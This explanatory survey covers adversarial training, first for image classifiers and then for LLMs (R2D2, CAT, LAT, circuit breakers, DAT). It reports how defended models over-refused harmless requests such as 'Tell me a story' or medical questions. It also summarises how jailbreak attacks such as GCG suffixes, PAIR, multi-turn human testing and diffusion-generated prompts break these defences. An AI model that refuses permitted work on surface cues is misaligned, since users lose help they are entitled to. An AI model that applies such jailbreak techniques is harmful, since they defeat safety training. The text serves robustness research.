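
Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect disappeared with a one-step attack that doesn't use the correct label and instead moves the picture towards the class the model rates least likely. A model trained and tested on this attack did better on ordinary pictures (77.3%) than on attacked ones (73.4%), as one would expect. The effect also disappeared with many-step attacks, presumably because their alterations are less predictable. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports that attacked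 pictures can be easier than ordinary ones even when the attack never uses the true label. If so, hiding the label from the attack may remove only part of the cue.

Removing label leaking did not make the models robust. With changes limited to 16 brightness levels, a model trained on the least-likely-class attack scored 73.9% against that attack. When Kurakin and colleagues replaced the attack's single large step with twenty small ones, the model's accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a model without adversarial training. Against a many-step version of FGSM, the trained model scored 23.2%, slightly below the undefended model's 25.9%.

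### How a model can defeat the search

A toy loss shows how one-step accuracy can be so misleading. Suppose an attacker can alter a picture in only one direction, by an amount $d$ between 0 and $e$, and the loss is

$$L(d)=\frac{4d(e-d)}{e^2}.$$

At $d=0$ the loss is zero and its slope is $4/e$. The slope is positive, so the one-step attack increases $d$ as far as it can, to $d=e$. A straight line with this slope would reach a loss of 4 there, but the actual loss is $L(e)=0$. The maximum loss is 1, at $d=e/2$. A search that takes steps of $e/4$ reaches a loss of 0.75 after one step and 1 after two, then stops because the slope is zero.

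If we multiply the loss by a number $h$, its peak becomes $h$ instead of 1, but the loss stays zero on both the ordinary picture and the one-step attack. Training on only these two points therefore does not favour $h=0$, where the model resists every allowed change, over $h=100$, where it fails badly between them.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, describe the same problem for real networks. If a model is flexible enough, there are at least two very different ways to bring the one-step training loss close to zero. The model can become robust, in which case

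$$L(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}})\approx\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx 0,$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. Or it can bend its loss near the training pictures so that the one-step attack goes astray, in which case

$$L(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}})\ll\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta).$$

They call this a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a program earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

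They then checked which solution the adversarially trained ImageNet model of Kurakin and colleagues had reached. On an undefended model, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a many-step attack could find. On the trained model, it achieved only 7%, because the gradients pointed in directions that were unhelpful to the attack. The loss had not become flat, since the trained model's gradients were larger on average than the undefended model's (0.17 against 0.10).

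A small change to the attack exposed the problem. The trained model's error rate was 26.6% under the ordinary one-step attack, but it rose to 64.8% when Tramèr and colleagues moved the picture by a small random amount before taking the gradient step, keeping the total change within the same limit. Two gradient steps without the random move gave 58.3%. Near the original picture, the model's own gradient was therefore less useful to the attacker than a random direction.

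Alterations computed on other models, which an attacker could make without access to the defended model, produced error rates of up to 36.3%, again higher than the direct attack. An attacker who knows a model's parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't, because both can use the same alterations. When the direct attack does worse, its search has probably missed effective alterations that exist.

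Adversarial training weakened the attack as well as teaching the model to handle its output. Tramèr and colleagues tested altered pictures on a separate, undefended classifier. Pictures made with an ordinary model's gradients produced an error rate of 39.2%, compared with 31.1% for those made with the trained model's gradients. Overfitting to the pictures produced by one attack would not explain this difference.

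Adding the random step to the training attack was not enough. On MNIST, a model trained this way scored over 90% against the randomised attack but 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps. Tramèr and colleagues had more success with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training alterations from other, fixed models. The model being trained can't influence those alterations, so it can't weaken them. For one ImageNet architecture, this cut the worst error rate from transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, compared with 20.2% on ordinary pictures. The test attacks came from models not used in training, so this is some evidence of protection beyond the exact training examples. Ensemble training did not protect against attackers with access to the parameters, whose randomised and two-step attacks still worked about as well as before.

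A 2017 competition for such defences also shows why average accuracy can mislead. Tramèr and colleagues report that the winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy over the submitted attacks, but only 11.8% against some of them. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy never fell below 53.6%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A model trained against one-step attacks can look robust for much of its training and then collapse within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a clear case on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). For about 23 epochs, their model did almost equally well against one-step and many-step attacks. Then its accuracy against one-step attacks rose from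 43.5% to 86.7%, while its accuracy against many-step attacks fell from 40.1% to zero. Anyone who tracked only the one-step attack used in training would have thought the defence had improved.

| Model and training attack | Accuracy against one-step attack | Accuracy against stronger attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNet, least-likely class (Kurakin and colleagues) | 73.9% | 1.5% (20 steps) |
| ImageNet, least-likely class (Tramèr and colleagues) | 73.4% | 41.7% (2 steps) |
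| MNIST, random move and one step (Tramèr and colleagues) | Over 90% | 18.0% (20 steps) |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM before the collapse (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | 43.5% | 40.1% (many steps) |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM after the collapse (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | 86.7% | 0.0% (many steps) |

The MNIST row uses the randomised one-step attack for both training and testing. The table omits the FGSM-trained model that showed label leaking because Kurakin and colleagues published many-step results only for the least-likely-class model.

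Several findings suggest that collapsed models have a loss shaped much like the toy one. Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a collapsed model and found that the harmful changes tended to lie between zero and the limit, whereas on a robust model they lay mostly near the limit. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that small changes, normally less harmful than large ones, became more harmful after the collapse. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) likewise reports that an FGSM-trained model could withstand the largest permitted change but fail on a smaller one in the same direction.

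Wong and colleagues could often avoid the collapse by starting the one-step attack from a random point within the allowed range. With a suitable step size, this raised accuracy against a many-step attack from 0.00% to 46.06%, and training took about 12 minutes. They thought the random start helped because the training examples covered the whole range of allowed changes instead of only its extremes.

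Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation and rejected it. They trained a model with a ten-step search but pushed every resulting pixel change to its limit, so the model never trained on anything in between. It reached 50.64% accuracy, about the same as ordinary ten-step training at 50.48%. They argue that random starts help mainly by making the average change smaller, because a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Shortening the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 without a random start gave 45.35% accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start.

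The toy loss behaves in the same way. Suppose the attack starts at a random $d$ between 0 and $e$ and takes a step of length $e$ in the direction of the slope, cut off at the edge of the range. A start to the left of the middle ends at $e$ and a start to the right ends at 0, so the attack still finds a loss of zero every time. With a step of $e/2$ the average loss is $2/3$, and the same half-step from a fixed start at $d=0$ finds the true maximum. Wong and colleagues saw a similar failure in their experiments when they doubled the step to $2\varepsilon$, so that every change again ended at the limit. Accuracy went back to 0.00% despite the random start.

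Shortening the step only postpones the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random-start method with its recommended step size worked up to a limit of 9/255 and collapsed at 10/255. They therefore measured how straight the loss was, using what they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_xL(x),\,\nabla_xL(x+\eta)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is a random change within the limit. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A linear loss has an alignment of 1. The toy loss has an average alignment of 0, because the slope at a random $d$ is as likely to be negative as positive. In the CIFAR-10 model, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch in which the defence collapsed.

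The collapse can happen even in a small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one layer and four filters, each of which responds to a small pattern of pixels. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. When they set it to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify particular filters responsible in deeper networks, so they added a penalty for low alignment to the training loss. This prevented the collapse even at a limit of 32/255, but it made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM, which cancelled much of the time saved by a one-step search.

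Catastrophic overfitting is still an open problem, though researchers know many ways to reduce it. *SORA* (2026) reviews remedies that add noise, vary the step size or reuse changes from earlier in training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a possible early warning, in which a few alterations that should raise the loss begin to lower it shortly before the collapse. It reports that penalising such cases eliminates the problem with little extra computation. The *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares fast training methods.

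Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed model has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the problem to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training data that later triggers a particular response. It suggests that the model overfits to the one-step alteration as if it were a trigger, which is close to the original idea of label leaking. These explanations may be compatible, since a model that can use the attack's pattern has less need to use the features in the picture.

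### Gradient masking

All these one-step failures involve gradient masking, where a model's gradients no longer lead an attack to inputs the model still gets wrong. Training produced the masking by itself in these cases, but developers can also build it into a defence, often without meaning to.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this happens. A defence may include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. A defence may also add randomness, so that the gradient changes from one run to the next, or pass the picture through so many successive computations that the gradient becomes vanishingly small or enormous. In each case a standard attack can fail even though harmful changes within the limit still exist.

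In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested how common the problem was. They developed an attack technique for each of the three types and tried them on nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They circumvented seven. Reviewers had judged these defences good enough to publish, so this is strong evidence that the field's usual tests were too weak. It doesn't show what share of all defences rely on masking, because the nine were one conference's selection and not a random sample.

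Masking can still make an attack harder, and an attacker without access to the parameters may not be able to get around it easily. But Tramèr and colleagues showed that such an attacker can break a masked model with alterations computed on a different model whose gradients are intact.

### What a stronger search achieved

Mądry and colleagues kept the same limit on pixel changes but searched more thoroughly for attacks within it. Wong and colleagues list the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 model, trained with a seven-step search, at 87.30% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 45.80% under attack, so the attacker still succeeds more than half the time. More importantly, the figure didn't collapse when others used stronger attacks. Wong and colleagues trained their own seven-step version with newer techniques and got 50.69% against an attack with 50 steps and ten random restarts. In 2020 they still described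 PGD training as empirically robust, after other researchers had broken many rival defences.

For very small networks, a program can check every permitted change, which is a better test than searching for a bad one. Wong and colleagues did this for MNIST models with a limit of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The model trained on many-step attacks was 97.66% accurate under PGD, and the exact method proved that its accuracy was at least 96.7% under any permitted change. PGD had therefore missed less than one percentage point of failures. The exact method was too slow for a limit of 0.3 or for larger networks, so the reported robustness of those models still depends on how good the attacks are.

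Wong and colleagues also showed that a one-step search doesn't always fail. Their random-start model performed almost identically on the same MNIST test, with 97.53% under attack and 96.8% proven. A one-step search can be good enough for training if the loss stays nearly linear, but nobody can tell from the one-step attack alone whether it has. Wong and colleagues therefore ran a short PGD attack on a small batch of training data at the end of each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. With this check, a model that would otherwise have ended at 0.00% accuracy reached 38.86%, still well below a model that never collapsed.

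Even a real success can depend on a peculiarity of the data. Tramèr and colleagues note that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are completely black or completely white. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, rounding every pixel to black or white undoes almost all of the damage. They added this rounding to an ordinary network with no adversarial training, and its error rate under a many-step attack was at most 11.4%, similar to that of Mądry and colleagues' model. A model can therefore have high robust accuracy on MNIST without being better at recognising the shapes of digits.

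### A strong search for one kind of change

The same MNIST model lost accuracy when an attacker used a change outside the allowed set. Tramèr and colleagues rotated digits by 20 degrees and then applied a many-step pixel attack, which reduced the accuracy of both the model of Mądry and colleagues and the rounding model to 65%. Without the pixel attack, the models' error rate on rotated digits was below 5%. When Tramèr and colleagues also flipped five random pixels in each image, accuracy fell below 50%. The search in training, however good, had never covered this combination.

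Researchers usually define the allowed set with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel, so an $\ell_\infty$ limit allows a faint alteration across the whole picture. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so an $\ell_1$ limit lets an attacker make large changes to a few pixels. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance and falls between the two. Guaranteed robustness under one norm can imply very little about robustness under another.

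Robustness can be narrow even within one norm. Kurakin and colleagues found that a model trained with a single value of $\varepsilon$ became robust only to that value, so they drew a new value at random for each training picture. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that adversarial training on MNIST did not succeed when the pixel limit was above 0.3. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker could erase the digit by turning every black or white pixel the same mid-grey.

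Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) argued in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that real attackers won't restrict themselves to small changes under one norm or keep using the same attack. Their evaluation framework for ImageNet models, ImageNet-UA, includes four new attacks and tests models on attacks that were absent from training, which researchers working on LLM defences would call held-out families. They concluded that existing defences "provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks" and that the usual $\ell_\infty$ tests gave too narrow a picture.

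The obvious response is to train on several kinds of change at once. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studied the trade-offs of doing so in theory and in experiments. One of its CIFAR-10 settings combined an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 with an $\ell_1$ limit of 2000/255. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker could change every value by up to 4/255, for a total change of about 48. The $\ell_1$ attacker was limited to a total of about 7.8, but could concentrate it on as few as eight values.

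A small example shows how defending against one of these attackers can conflict with defending against the other. Suppose each picture has one strong pixel and a hundred faint ones. In every cat picture the strong pixel is $+1$ and each faint pixel is $+0.05$, and in every dog picture these values are $-1$ and $-0.05$. One attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.1, and the other can make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2.

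A classifier that uses only the strong pixel always withstands the first attacker, who can't move that pixel past zero. A classifier that adds up the faint pixels always withstands the second, who can reduce a cat's total from 5 to 3 but not below zero. But no classifier can withstand both. The first attacker can turn a cat into a picture with a strong pixel of $+1$ and faint pixels of $-0.05$, and the second can turn a dog into the same picture by flipping its strong pixel. Any label for this picture will be wrong for one of the two animals. If half the pictures are cats and the attacker can choose either method, no classifier can guarantee more than 50% accuracy, the same as always answering "cat".

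The example proves that a trade-off can exist, and that more training or a larger network would not remove it. It doesn't show how severe the trade-off is for photographs, in which many features support the same label and few are so directly opposed. The trade-off is also hard to measure, because a weak attack would make a combined defence look better than it is. Maini, Wong and Kolter, who developed a different way of training against several norms, point out in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks from random points. With restarts, the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's models might have been even lower.

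Some protection carries over between attacks, particularly closely related ones. Kurakin and colleagues report that training on one kind of one-step attack protected against all the other one-step attacks they tried. A model trained on the least-likely-class attack scored 76.2% against FGSM, compared with 37.9% for an undefended model, though label leaking may have inflated the higher score. But in their own results, a model trained on a version of FGSM that uses the predicted label instead of the true one scored only 40.9% against ordinary FGSM. Even nearly identical formulas are therefore not a safe basis for predicting that protection will transfer from one attack to another.

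Tramèr and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect some transfer. They prove that a model robust to its fixed set of training attacks has a bounded error on a future attack, provided that the new attack is not too different from the old ones on average. Roughly, this means that models should rank in the same order of robustness against the new attack as against the old ones. This could explain why robustness carried over to pixel changes computed on unfamiliar models. It gives no reason to expect robustness to an attack that reverses the ranking, as in the cat and dog example, where the best classifier against one attacker is the worst against the other.

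Training models to resist several kinds of change at once remains difficult. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews attempts that use mixed training attacks, new loss functions, larger models and groups of models. It judges that their gains "remain limited" and that larger models and groups of models need too many resources for practical use. Evaluation has become broader, however. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests models under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits, with four attacks for each, and adds common image corruptions that involve no attacker. Such a test would make it much easier to detect a model that had learned to resist only one kind of pixel change.

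### What carries over to text

The lessons about weak search apply to language models with little change. If the training attack depends on the model being trained, a low loss can mean either that the model has become safer or that the attack has stopped working. Running the attack for more steps, starting it from different points and using attacks developed on other models can help to distinguish the two. The risk of confusing them may be greater for text, because tokens can't change by small amounts, which makes gradients a less accurate guide.

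Something similar to label leaking can also happen in refusal training. If a developer applies a role-play template only to harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them, the template predicts the correct response, just as the FGSM pattern predicted the correct label. The model can then learn to refuse role-play regardless of what the user asks for. It would pass a test that uses the same template, but it would probably refuse harmless stories too. Including harmless requests in the same template removes this particular cue.

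The success of Mądry and colleagues is harder to repeat with text, because it depended on an agreed set of small changes. Anyone can check whether a picture is within 8/255 of the original, and a change that small almost never turns a cat into a dog. Text has no comparable measure. The paired prompts in XSTest show that changing a couple of words can make a harmless request harmful. Translating a harmful request can change every word without changing its meaning. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore include prompts that deserve a different answer and exclude many that deserve the same one.

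Tramèr and colleagues asked whether anyone could list all the types of harmful change even for pictures, and left the question open. For text, the list would have to cover every attack family, including those nobody has thought of yet. A developer can thoroughly search a precisely defined set, such as all small changes to a prompt's embeddings, but that search doesn't cover attacks outside the set.

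## Adversarial training of language models

Adversarial training continually needs new attacks that make the current model fail. For images, a few small gradient steps find them quickly. Text changes one token at a time, so the same search is much slower. Some methods for LLMs still search for real text, while others alter the numbers that the model computes from the text. The choice determines which attacks the model trains on.

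### R2D2: training on optimised suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues released the training method R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) together with HarmBench. R2D2 trains a model against attacks generated by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a program that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens in that string to make a chosen harmful reply more likely. GCG took about 20 minutes to build one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far too slow to build a new attack from scratch for every training example.

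R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and updating them as the model changes. Each training step has three parts:

1. The program draws eight attacks from the pool and runs five rounds of GCG on them against the current model.
2. It adjusts the model to make the harmful replies less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.
3. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations, so that the model stays useful.

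Every 50 steps, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. If $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix, $y$ the harmful reply and $r$ the refusal, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{-\log\big(1-p_\theta(y\mid x,s)\big)}_{\text{away from harm}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(r\mid x,s)}_{\text{towards refusal}}\;+\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{chat}},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a reply and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{chat}}$ is the loss on ordinary conversations.

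Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way and compared it with Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but no adversarial training. The table shows attack success rates against both models on HarmBench's 400 text behaviours.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (plain request) | about 66% | 14.2% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt, another token-swapping search | 60.5% | 5.5% |
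| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 blocked nearly all attempts that used the attack it was trained on or a closely related one, and it also did well against jailbreaks written by people. It helped much less against PAIR and TAP, in which a second LLM repeatedly rewrites the request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several quite different attacks.

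The first two rows suggest that R2D2 taught the model a surface cue, possibly that a string of odd tokens is a reason to refuse. Plain harmful requests succeeded more often than requests with a GCG suffix, which is optimised to break the model. The difference was larger for contextual behaviours, where the plain request succeeded 48% of the time and GCG only 21%. Because GCG did worse than leaving the request alone, it had not found the worst case. Similarly, the ImageNet classifier with label leaking labelled attacked pictures more accurately than ordinary ones.

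Training on suffixes can still protect against suffixes the model has never seen. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports that training on suffixes of length $\Theta(\sqrt{M})$ is enough to resist suffixes of length $\Theta(M)$, where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, for large values". Doubling the training length should therefore protect against attacks about four times as long. This could save a lot of computation, because long suffixes take far more memory and time to optimise.

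The proof uses a simplified attack on a model that learns from examples in its prompt. Experiments on five widely used LLMs support the result. The models were trained on GCG suffixes of various lengths and then attacked with suffixes of other lengths. The defence does generalise, since the models resist attacks that are harder to produce than any in their training. But these attacks all belong to one family, so the results give no reason to expect protection against a request that another LLM has rewritten.

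### Altering the model's internal vectors

The main alternative is to leave the text alone and change the embeddings, the numbers that stand for its tokens. Embeddings can move by small amounts, so PGD works on them as it does on pictures, which *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives as the reason for the method's efficiency. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, called their version continuous adversarial training (CAT). For a harmful request with embeddings $x$, the search starts from a change $\delta^0$ and repeats the step

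$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Each step makes the harmful reply $y$ more likely, and a limit $\varepsilon$ keeps each token's embedding close to its original value. After ten steps, the program trains the model to refuse despite the change, using a loss much like R2D2's. The altered embeddings needn't correspond to any real words, so the model trains on attacks that no user could type.

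Updating the model once took 3.2 seconds with CAT and 26 minutes with R2D2, though R2D2's batches were four times as large. Xhonneux and colleagues tested 40 HarmBench behaviours and found that resistance to impossible inputs often carried over to real text. On Mistral 7B, training reduced the ASR of GCG from 87.5% to 17.5% and that of AutoDAN, which evolves more readable jailbreaks, from 65% to zero. Fine-tuning without the embedding attacks barely changed GCG's ASR in the two smaller models they tried, so the improvement came from training on the attacks.

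Protection against rewritten requests varied much more. PAIR's success rate fell only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral and stayed at 40% on the smaller Phi-3-Mini. A variant of the method, which compares the safe and harmful replies with those of the original model, reduced the success rates of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to zero on Phi-3-Mini. But an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance still worked on 17.5% of the requests.

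Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. They suggest using embedding attacks, which need less compute, to estimate the result of GCG. Their $p$-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of four models. All four were versions of one small LLM, and the comparison involved only suffixes, so the correlation can't support using embedding attacks to predict robustness in general.

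Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes similar changes deeper inside the model. An LLM processes text in a stack of layers, and after each layer every token has a new list of numbers, its hidden state. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a first part $f_\theta$, which turns a prompt into hidden states, and a second part $g_\theta$, which turns those states into a reply. The attack looks for

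$$\min_{\delta}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big),$$

where a small $L$ means that the harmful reply $y$ is likely. In practice they changed four layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the positions of the prompt. They expected this to work better than changing the input because deeper layers represent more abstract features. If so, one change to a hidden state might stand in for many different wordings.

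Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training on Llama 3 8B with a version that added both embedding and latent attacks. Refusal training alone reduced GCG's attack success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding the attacks reduced it to 0.9%. The added attacks made more difference against PAIR, whose success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% after refusal training alone but fell to 3.3% with the full method. The true rates may be lower, because they estimated by hand that, in some cases, most of the answers their judge marked as harmful were not harmful.

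*MixAT* (2025) combines text attacks with embedding attacks. It argues that earlier methods generalised less well because they trained either only on fast changes to embeddings or on a limited range of slower text attacks. One version includes GCG suffixes among its text attacks.

Training with circuit breakers, as described in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), pushes a model's hidden states for harmful text away from those of the original model, so that the model can no longer continue the harmful answer coherently. The training keeps the states for harmless text and refusals close to what they were, and it doesn't search for attacks. Because the method targets the harmful answer, it should in principle work however the attacker phrases the request. But the paper also found that the choice of training data influences which harmful inputs activate the circuit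 breakers, and Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, broke them every time with modified embedding attacks.

| Method | What training changes | Attacks seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Tokens at the end of a request | GCG suffixes |
| CAT | Embeddings of the request | Small embedding changes |
| LAT | Hidden states at several layers | Small hidden-state changes |
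| MixAT | Text and embeddings | Text attacks and embedding changes |
| Circuit breakers | The model's own states on harmful text | No attack search |

### When the model learns the grammar of its training requests

All these methods also depend on a finite collection of harmful text, and a model can learn irrelevant features of that collection. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed this when they chatted with the R2D2 model, which refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" HarmBench writes most of its harmful requests as commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands.

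Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style, such as asking the model to explain photosynthesis or describe how to bake a chocolate cake. The R2D2 model answered only 17 of them. They also rewrote harmful HarmBench requests as polite questions, and the model complied with 12.5%, although GCG had broken none of the 40 behaviours in their main test. The true figure may be higher because the judge missed several harmful answers. A grammatical cue in the training data had therefore led the model to refuse harmless commands and answer harmful questions.

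The over-refusal did not show up in the original evaluation. Common knowledge tests leave out the chat template, the standard formatting that marks a user's message, whereas safety tests include it. A model can therefore behave normally on a knowledge test and still refuse nearly everything in a chat. MT-Bench uses the template, but its questions are phrased differently from HarmBench's and so don't trigger the refusals. Mazeika and colleagues had reported an MT-Bench score of 6.0 for R2D2 and 6.5 for a comparable model, and took this as a sign that R2D2 had kept its general performance.

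CAT reduced the problem but did not remove it. Xhonneux and colleagues' Zephyr model answered almost all 40 harmless requests, but Phi-3-Mini answered only 65% after CAT, down from 97.5% before. When they put 5,700 multiple-choice knowledge questions into the chat template, the R2D2 model refused 308 and their Zephyr model refused 217. They acknowledge that their method still depends on the quality and breadth of the harmful dataset. Searching around the embeddings of harmful commands will not necessarily teach a model how to respond to questions.

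### Human testers and longer conversations

Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested these defences more widely in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired experienced testers to try to jailbreak four defended versions of Llama 3 8B and compared their success with that of six automated attacks. The testers could continue a conversation over many turns, while the automated attacks all used a single message. Unlike some of the automated attacks, the testers had no access to the model's parameters or output probabilities.

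Li and colleagues used 240 HarmBench behaviours and left out R2D2 because it had been trained against one particular attack. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per behaviour. If the first tester got only part of the harmful answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. The team counted an answer as harmful only if human reviewers and an LLM judge agreed that it was.

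| Defence | Best automated attack | Best-of-all, automated | Human testers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa, which trains refusal part-way through answers | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet, a closed model with circuit breakers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |

The paper's headline result, an attack success rate (ASR) above 70% against defences with reported rates in single digits, applies to LAT and Cygnet. The open circuit-breaker model had similarly low ASRs under automated attack but resisted human attackers better, and DeRTa was already weak against automated attacks. Cygnet's automated results come from its developers, whose set-up may have differed, so they are not directly comparable with its results against human attackers. Even so, a buyer relying on the automated scores would have preferred Cygnet to the open circuit-breaker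 model, which did considerably better against human attackers.

These results show that the automated tests missed many failures, but not which feature of the human attacks exposed them. The testers were skilled people who could adapt to each answer, take several turns and choose among three temperature settings, which control how random the model's replies are. About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn, but Li and colleagues did not test the same people with only one turn. They warn against treating the figures as a like-for-like comparison, partly because human testing costs far more. Even so, a determined attacker who cared about a single request could spend more than half an hour on it.

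Several testers wrote that particular words triggered the circuit-breaker model's defence and made the model produce gibberish. One said that even a question about what doctors do could trigger it, because the answer would eventually mention disease. These comments come from an optional survey and are weak evidence by themselves, but they are consistent with the model having learned to respond partly to vocabulary. Such a defence would block a medical student's questions and might miss an attacker who avoids the triggering words.

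### Generating prompts from harmful answers

CAT and LAT search thoroughly around the requests in the training set, but they don't add new kinds of request. In the risk decomposition, they address the weak inner search but not the coverage gap. Hu and colleagues try to address both with Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which generates a more varied set of prompts and then runs CAT on them.

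The prompts come from a diffusion LLM. Unlike an ordinary LLM, which writes from left to right, a diffusion LLM can fill in missing text at any position, so it can produce a plausible prompt for a given reply. Hu and colleagues started with harmful replies for 100 behaviours from HarmBench's training data and generated 1,000 prompts for each behaviour. They tested these on the model they wanted to defend and kept the 16 most effective per behaviour, or 1,600 in total. During training, a penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary conversations close to those of the original model.

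They expected diffusion-generated prompts to work on many models, because models learn from much the same text. A GCG suffix, by contrast, tends to exploit a peculiarity of the model it was optimised on. In their transfer tests, diffusion-generated prompts aimed at Llama 3 8B succeeded more often than GCG suffixes or random edits on five other models, including two with safety defences.

The table gives their main results for Llama 3 8B on 100 JailbreakBench behaviours. "Random edits" means scrambling letters and changing capitals, and "repeated request" means sending the unaltered question 1,000 times. The last column shows how many of XSTest's safe prompts the model answered.

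| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Repeated request | Diffusion prompts | Best-of-all | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
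| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The four earlier methods held GCG's success rate to between 3% and 9%, but diffusion-generated prompts broke them on 77% to 94% of the behaviours. DAT reduced this to 32%. Its best-of-all attack success rate (ASR) was 36%, less than half that of the next best defence. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, DAT's best-of-all ASR was 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT.

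An attack counts as successful here if any of its attempts works. Random edits got 1,000 attempts per request and PAIR got 20 steps, so it is safer to compare defences under the same attack than to rank the attacks. Even 1,000 random edits never broke CAT or LAT on Llama, and they broke CAT on only 11% of the behaviours on Qwen, so a large number of attempts doesn't by itself defeat the earlier defences.

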